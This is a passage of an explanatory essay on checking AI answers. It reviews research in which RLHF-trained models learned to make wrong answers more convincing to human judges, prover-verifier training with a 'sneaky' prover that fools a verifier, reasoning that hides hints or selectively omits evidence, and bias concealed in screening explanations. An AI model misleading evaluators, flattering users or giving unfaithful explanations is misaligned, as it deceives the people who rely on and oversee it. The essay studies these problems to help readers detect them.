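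Training a model on approval alone can favour making its wrong answers more convincing over making it more accurate. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its overall approval is 60%. If it becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If its accuracy stays the same but its wrong answers become convincing enough for people to approve 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5%.

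*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, and they could consult the story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and they could run it. To train the model on story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, to imitate the way people check code.

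| | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. To calculate the share of wrong answers that people accepted, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why that share rose.

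Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, for example by starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Contradictions are among the errors that readers catch most often, so readers lost one of their best ways to spot a wrong answer.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the reward models had never seen the stories, and that the model in training saw only a short extract, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn more reward mainly by making its answers sound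 correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer showed any sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original effect therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with people.

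The people in the 2024 experiment did accept more wrong answers after the RLHF training, but this is weak evidence that RLHF usually has that effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general incentive, and say it has caused problems in real products trained on their users' ratings. Those users may resemble the councillor more than a trained rater. If she gave the lamp memo a thumbs-up, she would be rating it without having seen the figures for other districts.

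### Training a model to convince a careful checker

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its reasoning harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school mathematics. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

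Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They used problems with known answers and repeated these steps for several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether solutions are right.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
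3. The researchers add both kinds of solution to the verifier's training material, so that it learns to resist the latest tricks.

The sneaky role makes this different from training on approval. When the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy could fall below 20%.

Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions, spending at most 45 seconds on each, to test whether people benefited too. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and it solved more problems. This is surprising because the training used no human judgments.

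The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but this finding comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers consider potentially flawed. The method fails when the verifier is too weak to check anything, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict the verifier's mistakes.

Training a model to write readable solutions made it less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this was because one model had to both solve the problems and make the solutions readable. They proposed having a second model rewrite the first one's solutions.

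In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used small, older models. They trained a solver to get right answers, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a verifier could check. The solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both was right 22.3% of the time. The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

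Both experiments needed an answer key for training, and nobody has one for the question of whether street lamps cut burglary. The contractors could do school mathematics but had little time, so it is uncertain whether such training would help someone who has plenty of time but doesn't know the subject.

### A sound argument can hide how the model got there

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. Researchers more often call displayed reasoning faithful if it shows how the model reached its answer. A translation can meet the first definition but not the second, because the solver may have found the answer in a different way than the translation describes.

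An argument can be sound without being faithful, and the reverse. A model could guess an answer and then write a valid proof of it. It could also accurately report a bad reason, such as choosing option C because the user had hinted at it. In the hint experiments described earlier, models usually didn't mention the hint.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 simple mathematics problems. They then deleted one sentence from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a very different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

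In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total. The model's reasoning included these four sentences, shortened here:

- A: Okay, James is doing sprints.
- B: He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each is 60 metres.
- C: Let me break this down step by step.
- D: Let's understand the components.

Participants had to choose which of the four sentences had influenced a later one, which gave the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The correct answer was C, though most readers would probably choose B, which contains the number. Without C, the model began to plan its next step instead of repeating the length of a sprint.

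Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. Participants were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% of the time on Qwen3's.

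This is good evidence that people can't tell just by reading what influenced a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence about what influenced the final answer. The question also gives the length of a sprint, so deleting sentence B may change nothing even if the model needs that fact, because it can get it from the question. Deleting sentence C changed what the model wrote next, but the model might still have reached the same total.

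The experiment also doesn't show that people are bad at checking arguments. Both models had solved all 15 problems correctly. A participant who couldn't tell why the model mentioned 60 metres at that point could still check the number against the question and multiply it by nine.

### When does it matter how the model reached its answer?

If readers can check the premises behind a single conclusion, they can usually judge it from the argument alone, even if the model wrote the argument to fit an answer it had already chosen. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, even a perfectly accurate account of how the model reached it wouldn't make it follow.

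How the model reached its answer matters more when the reader has to rely on its choice of evidence. A model that favours the answer its user wants may cite only accurate figures but leave out those that count against that answer, so each step the reader checks will pass. She can guard against this by asking the question again without revealing which answer she wants, or by asking for the best evidence against the answer she was given.

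Checking explanations one at a time can also miss problems when an organisation uses a model to make the same kind of decision many times. For example, a council might use a model to screen 500 grant applications. The model rejects one from a poor district and gives an incomplete budget as the reason. This may be true and a good reason for rejection. But if the model approves equally incomplete budgets from richer districts, the explanation leaves out what made the difference. No one would discover this by checking the rejected application alone.

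Developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions face a similar problem. They want to predict what the model will do next, and a sound argument for its last answer may not help.

Some statements about the process are also evidence in the argument. If the memo includes the sentence "I compared Eastside with 12 similar towns", the conclusion may depend on whether the model made that comparison. The reader can ask for the towns' names and figures, then check them as she would any other source.

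Asking the model why it gave an answer only produces more displayed reasoning. A better test is to change one detail and see whether the answer changes. The council could resubmit the rejected application with only the district changed. The councillor could ask about the lamps several times with a sentence saying that the council has already ordered them, and several times without it, because models can give different answers to identical questions. If the model usually supports the lamps only when the question includes that sentence, the sentence influenced its advice, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

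Roytburg and colleagues left models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 out of their comparison because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A reader can still use this test to check the argument in a summary, but she has even less reason than with the full reasoning to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.
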